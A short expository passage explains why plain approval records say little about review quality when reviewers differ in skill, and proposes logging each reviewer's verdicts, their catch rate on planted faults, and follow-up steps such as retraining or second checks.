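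Ordinary approval records are weak evidence that review is working when reviewers differ in skill. An approval looks the same in the log whether the reviewer misses one fault in 20 or half of them. To tell these reviewers apart, the agency needs to record who gave each verdict and how that person did on the faults planted in the same week's queue. It also needs to record what it did next, such as retraining the weakest reviewer or having a second person check that reviewer's verdicts.
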